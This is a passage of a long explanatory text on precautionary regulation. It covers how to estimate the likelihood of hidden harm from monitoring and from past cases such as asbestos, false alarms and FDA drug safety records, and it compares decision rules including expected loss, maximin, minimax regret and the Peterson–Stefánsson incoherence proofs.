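The companies that the software ranked in the riskiest tenth were 3.5 times as likely as the average company to have a recorded incident in 2025. Among companies with no incident before 2024, the ratio was 2.4. The ranking is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but the result is weak evidence about hidden misconduct because the test counted only recorded incidents. Iwata and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not remove the bias towards visible companies. The method assumes that recorded offenders resemble unrecorded ones, but large companies attract more attention than small ones.

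Bello and colleagues searched 4.9 million crash records from four US states for wildlife collisions that police had not marked as such. These collisions tend to involve one vehicle leaving a rural road at night, and software can recognise the pattern whether or not the officer recorded an animal. To test the method, the team removed the wildlife label from half of the known collisions in Colorado's records. The missing cases made up 1.91 per cent of all crashes, and the software estimated 1.89 per cent.

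That is impressively close, but the test was easier than real use would be. The team removed labels evenly, and the software seems to have learned the pattern from the complete records, which an agency with a real reporting gap would not have. When the team trained the software on three states and applied it to the fourth, it estimated Iowa's share of wildlife crashes at 1 to 3 per cent, compared with a recorded 14 per cent, and Illinois's at almost zero, compared with a recorded 5.3 per cent. A regulator who trained similar software on hospital records could expect similar errors if doctors had overlooked the harm mainly in one group, such as elderly patients whose symptoms they put down to age.

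## Using past cases to judge how likely hidden harm is

Correcting for missed and unreported cases improves the evidence, but the updating formula still requires a prior. An official who has no figure for a product can ask how often similar products that seemed safe have turned out to be harmful. Medical researchers have studied this question by listing every new drug approved in a given period and counting the ones that later had safety problems. These counts are more useful than the famous disasters, such as asbestos, or famous false alarms that writers on precaution usually cite.

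### A century of warnings about asbestos

The best-known collection of disasters is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains 14 case studies of hazards on which governments acted late or not at all. The agency's second volume (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT. Leaded petrol is typical. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that experts warned about it in 1925. Europe phased it out only between 1998 and 2005.

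Asbestos took even longer. Gee and Greenberg begin *Asbestos* with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease, who said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

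By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 British inspectors reported that asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, affected 66 per cent of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, but none of those who had worked with it for less than four. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first controls on asbestos dust, but it brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The epidemiologist Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. The British government adopted a complete ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

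A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030.

Gee and Greenberg give a reason for the delay that applies to any slow disease. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually becoming less dusty. Workers who fell ill had breathed the dust of decades earlier, so a manufacturer could say that conditions had since improved and were now safe. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. Murray made this argument in 1906, and researchers who had studied the Rochdale workers were still making a version of it in 1964.

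Governments ignored recorded warnings about asbestos for a long time. In most of the agency's other historical cases, too, someone gave an early warning and the harm proved real. These cases therefore do not directly show how likely hidden harm is when monitoring has found nothing and nobody has given a warning.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume also looked for cases of excessive precaution. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none of the suggestions suitable. Hansen and Tickner took up the question again in a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The chapter is based on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

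They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a few works. They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent, on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international and national bodies where these existed, and usually rejected a case if the reviews disagreed.

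| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind these cancers does not operate in people. Irradiation kills germs in food, but the FDA withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and was slow to approve other uses. The World Health Organization declared the method safe in 1981. Southern corn leaf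 blight destroyed much of the American maize harvest in 1970, so the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971, but the disease did much less damage that year.

The fourth false positive was a vaccination campaign. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. They voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed it.

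No epidemic came. By mid-December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, six of them fatal, and they suspended the campaign. They estimated the rate at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated, compared with less than one per million in everyone else. At those rates, 200 to 400 cases would follow 40 million vaccinations, and fewer than 40 of them would have happened without the vaccine. The campaign cost federal and local government about $125 million, and the 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million.

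Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on what scientists knew at the time. The final bill was about 6 per cent of the estimated $3.9 billion the country lost to the 1968 influenza pandemic, which also killed about 33,000 Americans. A false positive is therefore not always a bad decision, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the harm never occurs.

The experts judged the Fort Dix strain by the new strains they knew about, all of which had caused epidemics. Those strains were probably a biased sample, because in 1976 scientists would seldom have noticed a strain that infected a few people and died out. An official who estimates the likelihood of hidden harm from a list of famous chemical disasters can make the same mistake.

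### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. They make a good case against the critics' lists of alleged false alarms, since nearly a third of the examples were real risks, including damage to the ozone layer, industrial chemicals called PCBs, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The lists are therefore weaker evidence that precaution usually goes wrong than they first appeared.

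The 88 cases cannot show how often precaution goes wrong. That rate is the number of unnecessary restrictions divided by the number of all precautionary restrictions, but Hansen and Tickner started from critics' accusations, 11 of which involved no regulation at all. If regulators had imposed 1,000 precautionary restrictions, critics could have written about the same 88 cases, and Hansen and Tickner could have confirmed the same four as unnecessary, whether 10 of the 1,000 were unnecessary or 300. The false negatives cannot give a rate either, because editors chose them as instructive examples.

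The result also depends on how the 32 unresolved cases are treated. If they are excluded, 4 of the remaining 32 cases were false alarms, or 12.5 per cent, and the other 28 were real risks. If all the unresolved cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, 36 of 64 would be false alarms, or 56 per cent.

Many of those cases may never be resolved. Showing that something is harmless takes a lot of research, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Hansen and Tickner note that saccharin and irradiated food are often described as among the most thoroughly tested hazards. If a regulator needlessly bans an obscure chemical, researchers have little reason to test it further and nobody uses it any more, so the mistake may never be discovered. Because monitoring for false positives is weak, a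 short list of them is weak evidence that they are rare.

Another objection is that the 2007 study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Cox (2007), who welcomed the attempt to test the precautionary principle, argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study did this in some cases by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and in others by taking a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria could miss false positives even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published the full list so that they could do so.

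The definition also excludes excessive action against a real but small risk. In a critique published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance gives the example of old ceiling coatings that contain very little asbestos. Householders who replace the boards must dispose of them as though they were truly hazardous. (The Scientific Alliance also wrongly claims that Hansen and Tickner called the evidence on the MMR vaccine unresolved. They classed the MMR case as an alarm without regulation, because health agencies had gone on recommending the vaccine.) The National Academies say more generally that few actual decisions are as clear-cut as "true positive" and "false positive" suggest.

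Excessive action against a real risk can kill people. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident itself. This would not count as a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because reactor accidents do happen. The comparison also doesn't prove that the shutdown was a mistake. The additional deaths should be compared with the harm from further accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, which is much harder to measure than a rise in winter deaths.

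### Steel's historical argument

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues more carefully from the same kind of history. According to Boyer's (2019) review of his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel observes that governments have often responded to serious environmental problems after long and damaging delays, but have seldom rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. Policy therefore leans towards delay, and a precautionary rule would make it more balanced.

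This argument depends on delay causing more total damage than haste, so it does not require an exact error rate. One disaster can outweigh many false alarms. Gee and Greenberg put the eventual toll of asbestos in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths, and none of the four false positives caused harm close to that scale. There are also reasons to expect the pattern to continue. Hansen and Tickner cite research suggesting that agencies avoid acknowledging a problem because the public would then expect them to solve it and the affected industry may challenge them. Risk assessors also tend to treat unidentified hazards as posing zero risk.

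Boyer thinks Steel's historical cases support a narrower principle than the one Steel defends. The cases are about public policy towards health and environmental catastrophes, where scientists could describe a plausible mechanism, but Steel also applies the principle to pre-emptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. By the same reasoning, the cases give little support for restricting a product when nobody can say how it would do harm.

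Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, argues that a history of harm does not show that governments following a precautionary rule would have done better, since they might have applied it badly or to the wrong things. Whether past delays were errors also depends on how much people should have been willing to give up for safety, and Munthe thinks Steel needs an ethical theory to settle that. This second objection seems weak for asbestos, because substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s and few people would now defend the delay. It is stronger where the restricted product would have saved lives.

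In a review of Steel's book, Manson warns that precaution could be double counted if scientists, regulators and governments each lean towards it over the same technology. An official persuaded by Steel should therefore make a single, explicit correction. If past estimates of harm were too low, the official can raise the prior probability of harm. If the estimates were sound but governments demanded too much proof before acting, the official should leave the prior unchanged. In either case, the history does not show whether a particular product's prior should be 2 or 20 per cent.

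### Counting every new drug

Researchers can calculate a rate if they list all the products first and look for harm afterwards. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, did this for all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. According to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* (2017), they found 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications (public notices from the FDA). These events affected 32 per cent of the medicines, or about 71.

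These medicines had all passed the tests required for sale, but most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the risk of that reaction could still be as high as 1 in 333.

In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied a newer and narrower group, the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 through a faster route that relies on early signs of benefit. By April 2025 the FDA had taken safety action on 36 of them, or 69 per cent, typically about two years after approval. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated a 20 per cent chance of a new boxed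 warning or withdrawal over 25 years.

| Group of drugs | Harm counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new medicines, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| 222 new medicines, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal | 1.4% |
| 52 cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | Any safety action, including ordinary new warnings | 69% |
| 52 cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | New boxed warning | 12% |
| 52 cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3.8% |
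| Older group of US drugs | Boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years | 20% |

Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. The 69 per cent figure for cancer drugs includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. By Downing's definition, 6 to 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (12 to 23 per cent) had a safety event, depending on how much the categories overlap. That is below Downing's 32 per cent, though some of the cancer drugs had been on sale for less than five years.

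All of these figures include only harms that somebody discovered. If 40 per cent of drugs had a serious hidden harm and monitoring eventually revealed half of those harms, researchers would record 20 per cent. Longer follow-up helps, but the FDA warned about DES 24 years after approving it for preventing miscarriage, so DES would have looked safe in a study with 11.7 years of follow-up. The figures can also be too high, because the FDA sometimes issues a notice about a suspicion that later proves unfounded, and many drugs with a new warning still do more good than harm.

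Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may make harm easier to detect. For 13 of the cancer drugs, the FDA had required safety analyses in the studies meant to confirm that the drug worked. It later took safety action on 12 of those 13, compared with 24 of the other 39. Another explanation is that the FDA asked for safety analyses when it was already worried about a drug, and there are too few drugs to tell which explanation is right.

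### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past products that an official uses to set a prior. There is usually more than one to choose from. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among psychiatric drugs than among others, but fewer than half as many among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. A psychiatric drug with a quick review belongs to both groups, so someone who wanted to restrict it could cite the first and the manufacturer could cite the second.

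It helps to define the harm before choosing the class of past cases. An official deciding whether to withdraw a drug needs the rate of harms serious enough to justify withdrawal, which is closer to 1 per cent than to 32 per cent. The class should also depend only on facts known before monitoring began, such as the type of drug and the route to approval. A class such as "chemicals that caused controversy" depends on what happened later, which is the weakness of the 88 cases.

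A narrower class of past cases resembles the product more closely but contains fewer cases. Three withdrawals among 222 medicines give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 3.9 per cent, while two withdrawals among 52 cancer drugs give about 0.5 to 13 per cent. The rate for the cancer drugs is nearly three times as high, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. An official assessing a new cancer drug could reasonably report both rates.

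The likelihood of hidden harm is harder to judge for products other than drugs. Drug companies test their products on people before sale, and regulators monitor them afterwards, but many industrial chemicals get much less testing and monitoring. A rate based on drugs could be too high for other products, because drugs are designed to alter the body and may be more dangerous to begin with, or too low, because researchers are more likely to notice the harm drugs do.

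Because of these problems, the prior is best stated as a range, with the class and assumptions behind each end. For example, an official may want to know the chance that a drug sold for seven years without a boxed warning has a hidden harm serious enough to deserve one or to justify withdrawal. In the older study, the chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal was 20 per cent over 25 years, and about half of the new boxed warnings came within the first seven. If withdrawals followed the same timetable, about 10 drugs in 100 would have received a warning or been withdrawn by now, leaving 90 with neither.

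If monitoring eventually finds every such harm, 10 of those 90 drugs are harmful, or 11 per cent. If it finds only half, the prior was 40 per cent and another 20 harmful drugs will never be identified, so 30 of the 90 are harmful, or 33 per cent. The official should therefore report a prior of 20 to 40 per cent at approval, and 11 to 33 per cent after seven clean years. The second range already accounts for those seven years, so applying the updating formula to them again would count the same evidence twice. A larger group of drugs would not narrow the range much, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from not knowing what share of harms monitoring ever finds.

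## Deciding how much an uncertain harm should count

An official who puts the chance of a hidden harm at between 11 and 33 per cent needs three more estimates to decide whether to restrict the product: how much damage the harm would do, how much of that damage a restriction would prevent, and what losses the restriction would cause.

### The probability at which a restriction pays

The standard way to combine these figures is to compare expected losses. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 5 per cent chance of losing $200 million counts as $10 million. Suppose the food additive, if it is harmful, does $200 million of damage a year, including medical costs, lost work and a dollar value for each death. The official can limit the additive to a few kinds of food, which would cost $5 million a year and prevent 80 per cent of the damage.

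If the additive is harmful, the restriction prevents $160 million of damage a year. It costs $5 million a year either way. On average, therefore, the official gains by restricting whenever the probability of harm is above 5/160, or 3.1 per cent. This is the action threshold. In general, if a measure costs C and removes a share e of a loss L:

action threshold = C / (eL)

After ten years in which monitoring found no harm but may have been unable to detect it, the probability of harm was still 5.3 per cent. At that probability, the restriction prevents an expected $8.4 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs. Treating the ten years as independent tests gave a probability of 0.03 per cent, which reduces the expected saving to less than $50,000 a year. An official who overlooked the possible blind spot would therefore leave the additive unrestricted and lose an average of $3.4 million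 a year.

Officials can calculate the threshold before any evidence arrives, which makes it harder to adjust afterwards to suit a conclusion. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the damage would be $50 million instead of $200 million, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent. The cost must also include any benefits lost by restricting the product. If the additive preserves food, and restricting it would cause $4 million of food poisoning a year, the total cost is $9 million. The threshold is then 5.6 per cent, so the official should not restrict the additive at 5.3 per cent.

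Multiplying a possible loss by its probability makes a 5 per cent chance of losing $200 million count the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Many supporters of precaution think the chance of the larger loss is worse. The method also requires a single probability, which an official may not have, and leaves out what might be gained by waiting for better evidence.

### Four rules for a range of probabilities

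Suppose the official cannot decide how good the monitoring was, and will say only that the probability of harm lies between 0.03 per cent and 9.5 per cent. The upper figure assumes monitoring that would almost certainly miss the harm. The action threshold falls inside this range, so expected losses favour waiting at the low end and restricting at the high end. The table shows the expected yearly loss at each end, and the loss if the additive is harmful, all in millions of dollars.

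| Option | Probability 0.03% | Probability 9.5% | Additive is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.06 | 19.0 | 200 |
| Restrict | 5.0 | 8.8 | 45 |

Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity" and have proposed several rules for it. Under one of them, gamma-maximin, the official judges each option by the worst probability in the range, and so compares 19.0 with 8.8 and restricts. Only the top of the range affects the answer, so the official would also restrict if the range ran from 0.03 to 3.2 per cent. This is sensible if every probability in the range has reasonable support, but if the top comes from a single poor study, that study in effect determines the decision.

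A less pessimistic official can use the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the two ends of the range. Equal weights give a probability of 4.8 per cent, which is above the threshold. The official restricts as long as the pessimistic end gets at least about a third of the weight. No experiment can show what the weight should be, because it expresses how cautious the official wants to be. An official who sets it after seeing the numbers can choose a weight that supports either decision.

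Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Waiting costs up to $10.2 million a year more than restricting, at the top of the range, while restricting costs up to $5 million more than waiting, at the bottom. The official therefore restricts. For these two options, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range.

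Adding a third option can change this result, even if nobody wants that option. Suppose a colleague proposes approving the additive for more foods, which would earn $10 million a year but raise the possible damage to $370 million. The largest regret is now $10.2 million for waiting, $14.9 million for restricting and about $16 million for the new proposal. The official should now wait, even though the only change was adding the worst of the three options.

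Plain maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, regardless of probabilities. Restricting could lose $45 million and waiting could lose $200 million, so the official restricts, and would do the same if the chance of harm were one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between one option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another worth 15 or 5. Someone using maximin takes the first, even if there is a 99 per cent chance that the second will be worth 15.

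All four rules can favour restricting the additive, mainly because the restriction is cheap. They differ in how expensive it would have to become before they favoured waiting.

| How the official decides | Highest yearly cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| Expected loss at 0.03% | $0.05 million |
| Minimax regret, or equal weight on both ends | $7.6 million |
| Expected loss at 5.3% | $8.4 million |
| Worst probability in the range | $15.2 million |
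| Plain maximin | $160 million |

If the restriction cost $10 million a year, only an official using the worst probability or plain maximin would still impose it. Minimax regret is slightly less cautious here than expected loss at 5.3 per cent, although people often present it as a precautionary rule.

Two rules that both seem cautious can also recommend opposite actions. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and officials could treat it with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die either way. The treatment would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

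The worst outcome of treating the lake is therefore −17, if it dies anyway, and the worst outcome of leaving it alone is −12. An official using maximin leaves it alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it, so an official using minimax regret treats it. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Their case looks stronger here, since the only reason to leave the lake untreated under maximin is that it may already be doomed.

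### When the measure has hidden harms of its own

So far we have assumed that the restriction's cost is known. But manufacturers might replace the additive with a newer one that nobody has monitored for long. Suppose the substitute, if harmful, would also do $200 million of damage a year. If the original additive has an estimated 5.3 per cent chance of being harmful, a 1.7 per cent chance that the substitute is harmful would cancel the net benefit of the restriction.

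An official who judges every option by its worst probability must apply the same rule to the substitute. If the substitute's probability of harm could be as high as 10 per cent, the expected loss from restricting rises from $8.8 million to $28.8 million, compared with $19 million for waiting, so the official should wait. With plain maximin, the answer changes as soon as harm from the substitute is possible at all, because both additives could prove harmful, for a total loss of $245 million.

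Officials can easily apply a cautious rule only to the product under suspicion. An official who uses the worst-case estimate for a suspect additive but a best guess for its replacement is not being cautious about people's health, and may expose them to more danger.

### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. On his reading, the strong version requires officials to regulate anything that might endanger people's health, their safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that regulation nearly always creates a possible risk as well, so the principle rules out regulating as well as not regulating.

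In the American dispute over arsenic in drinking water, keeping the limit at 50 parts per billion might, in the worst case, lead to more than 100 deaths a year. Each year, a limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million and might prevent as few as six deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells containing more arsenic.

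Spending the money might cause deaths, because poorer people are less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million. At $7 million per death, the tighter limit could kill about 30 people a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures and accepts that the effect is disputed, but he argues that it is plausible enough to trigger the strong principle. By the same estimates, the $5 million restriction on the additive would cause between 0.1 and 0.7 deaths a year.

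Sunstein argues that the strong principle can still seem to give clear advice because of how people think about danger. They notice losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind, so they see the danger of a new drug more readily than the deaths caused by its delay. He admits that the principle can do some good by drawing attention to environmental risks that officials would otherwise neglect, but adds that the benefits of a new technology can be neglected too.

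This is a good argument against a rule that applies whenever a harm is plausible. A rule that required more evidence might apply to only one of the options.

### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's consistency test

Defenders of precaution have tried to limit the principle so that it no longer forbids everything. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, keeps maximin but restricts it to decisions that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

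- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in an unacceptable outcome.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

The additive probably fails this test, because the official has at least a rough range of probabilities and a country could absorb a loss of $200 million a year. DES after 1953 fits the test better, at least for anyone who had thought of the danger to the children. Withdrawing it from pregnant women would have given up almost nothing, and the possible harm was unacceptable.

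Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that these conditions select the easy cases. If a precaution costs almost nothing and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, other rules will usually recommend it too. The conditions therefore give officials little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might fail, which is when they need it. *There is no core to precaution* also disputes Gardiner's approach, arguing from the practices of navigators that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

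Steel also rejects several other repairs. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not prevent paralysis if the precaution's side effects meet the same standard. Another repair is to consider only the danger the precaution is meant to address, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection would not have to consider whether they encourage resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm.

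His own solution builds on proportionality, the idea that a response should match the risk. He divides it into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that officials cannot justify a precaution by a standard that would also rule it out. Efficiency requires them to choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

Suppose the official's standard is to restrict any additive that has a plausible way of causing serious illness. If both the original additive and its substitute do, that standard cannot justify a switch. A more demanding standard might require consistent results from several animal studies. If the original meets it and the substitute does not, the official can restrict the original. If both meet it, the official could instead lower the permitted dose, as long as manufacturers would not respond by using the substitute.

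Using a consistent standard answers Sunstein's objection when the evidence is clearly better on one side. It also has an advantage over comparing expected losses, because no one has to put a price on a life. But the official still has to choose the standard, and may be able to pick one that gives the desired answer. The arsenic case would also remain difficult, because scientists disagreed about both the danger of low doses and the deaths caused by regulatory spending.

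### Peterson's proofs

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published two proofs that certain precautionary rules conflict with other things people expect of a rational choice. In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007), he rejects even moderate versions of the principle as a guide to action.

The simpler proof concerns a rule under which officials compare only the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose two designs for a chemical plant each have a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident. Design A has a 7 per cent chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a 3 per cent chance of one that kills 10,000. With design B, these chances are reversed. Under the rule, the designs are equally acceptable because the total chance of catastrophe is the same. But design A is better, since the worse accident is less likely. An official can avoid this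 contradiction by also considering how bad each catastrophe would be.

The conclusion of Peterson's other proof is harder to avoid. The proof's precautionary rule requires officials to reject an option that is "sufficiently more likely" than another to cause a catastrophe, if the catastrophes are equally bad and neither chance is negligible. Peterson also assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, that officials can rank all the options, and that they never prefer an option to one that is at least as good whatever happens.

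For example, suppose two energy plans have these chances:

| Plan | Catastrophe | Ordinary result | Excellent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Y | 2% | 10% | 88% |

An official might accept Y because it makes an excellent result much more likely. But if doubling the chance of catastrophe counts as making it "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary rule requires the official to reject Y.

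*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows that it does not help a defender to say that one percentage point is too small to count. Suppose only an increase of five points counts, and enough extra benefit can make up for any single point. A plan with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe can then be at least as good as one with a 1 per cent chance, a 3 per cent plan at least as good as the 2 per cent plan, and so on up to 6 per cent. The 6 per cent plan should therefore be at least as good as the 1 per cent plan, but the rule requires the official to reject it.

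Officials could avoid this by ignoring risks below a fixed level. Stefánsson shows that such a threshold creates another problem when they approve products one at a time. Suppose officials accept any chemical with less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten manufacturers each submit one with a 0.5 per cent chance. Officials would approve all ten, even if the combined chance is 4.9 per cent and they would have rejected the ten as a group. To prevent this, they would have to assess every chemical that anyone might ever submit as a single group.

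The action threshold does not have this problem as long as the losses from different products add up. It sets the point at which a particular measure saves more than it costs, so if each restriction in a set is worthwhile, the whole set is too.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Stewart's extension

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his assumptions. He first objects that the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when nobody can list them. His examples include the hole in the ozone layer.

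His second objection is that the proof assumes what a supporter of precaution denies. If some outcomes are so terrible that no ordinary benefit can make up for them, an official should never accept a greater chance of one in return for cheaper electricity. More generally, it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another. On this view, the proof shows only that two opposed principles contradict each other.

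He also argues that Peterson has misdescribed precaution, because the rule compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. Suppose a leaking nuclear power station can be repaired in two ways. The first would kill the repair team in one scenario, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a 4 per cent chance. The rule favours the second repair because it compares 10 per cent with 4, even though the second repair's total chance of killing the team is 20 per cent.

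Stefánsson replies that scenarios with identical results should be merged, which removes the problem in this example. He accepts that the problem could return if the catastrophes differed, so he applies the rule only where each option has one possible catastrophe. This narrower rule is enough for the proof, because anyone who accepts a general precautionary rule should also accept what it implies in simple cases.

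Steel had raised a different objection to the assumption about trade-offs. If an official knows only that the evidence is "strong" or "minimal" and that an outcome is "good" or "catastrophic", nobody can say which benefit would exactly offset a given increase in risk. Stefánsson shows that the proof requires only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in risk, even if it doesn't offset it exactly.

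Peterson suggested that the proof could also cover outcomes whose value people cannot compare, such as saving an 80-year-old and saving a 10-year-old. Boyer-Kassem doubted this and defended his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that Peterson was right about this. He assumes only that officials can pick out one or more acceptable options from any set they face, not that they can rank all the options or compare the likelihood of all events. He also drops the assumption about options that are at least as good whatever happens. His trade-off assumption is much weaker, requiring only one pair of options in which the one that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Under the precautionary rule that option is not acceptable, so the rule and the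 assumption conflict directly.

This defeats the reply that the values cannot be compared, but it also makes the contradiction less surprising, because Stewart's trade-off assumption is close to a direct denial of the precautionary rule. A supporter of precaution can consistently keep the rule by refusing every such trade-off. Stefánsson considers that refusal "too implausible to deserve serious discussion". He points out that most people support AI research for benefits such as fewer road deaths, even when they know that scholars have warned of catastrophe.

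Boyer-Kassem's objection about unknown outcomes still partly holds. Stewart allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that precaution can be usefully applied without one. Stefánsson concedes that the proofs do not model decisions in which people know they may have missed an outcome, but says nobody has yet produced a precise and plausible rule for those decisions.

Peterson's work shows that an official who accepts some trade-offs cannot also follow a rule that forbids them, not that caution is irrational. Judging each option by the highest probability of catastrophe in the range avoids this conflict, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh a greater risk.

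Stewart suggests using that rule only as a second step. The official first removes every option that isn't best at some probability in the range, then chooses among the rest using the worst probability. For the additive, waiting is best at 0.03 per cent and restricting is best at 9.5 per cent, so both options remain. The official then restricts the additive because 9.5 per cent is the worst probability.

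The order in which a method considers expected value and the avoidance of catastrophe can matter. Suppose one of two preservatives is certain to do $100 million of damage, but nobody has any idea which. Officials can ban either one, or partly restrict both at a cost of $60 million whichever is harmful. Banning the wrong one would lose $100 million, so judging each option only by its worst-case probability favours restricting both. But at any given probability, banning the one more likely to be harmful has an expected loss of at most $50 million. Stewart's method, which considers expected value first, therefore rules out restricting both, even though many cautious people would prefer that option. Paul Bartha and his co-authors put the avoidance of catastrophe before expected value.

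### Separating disputes about probability from disputes about values

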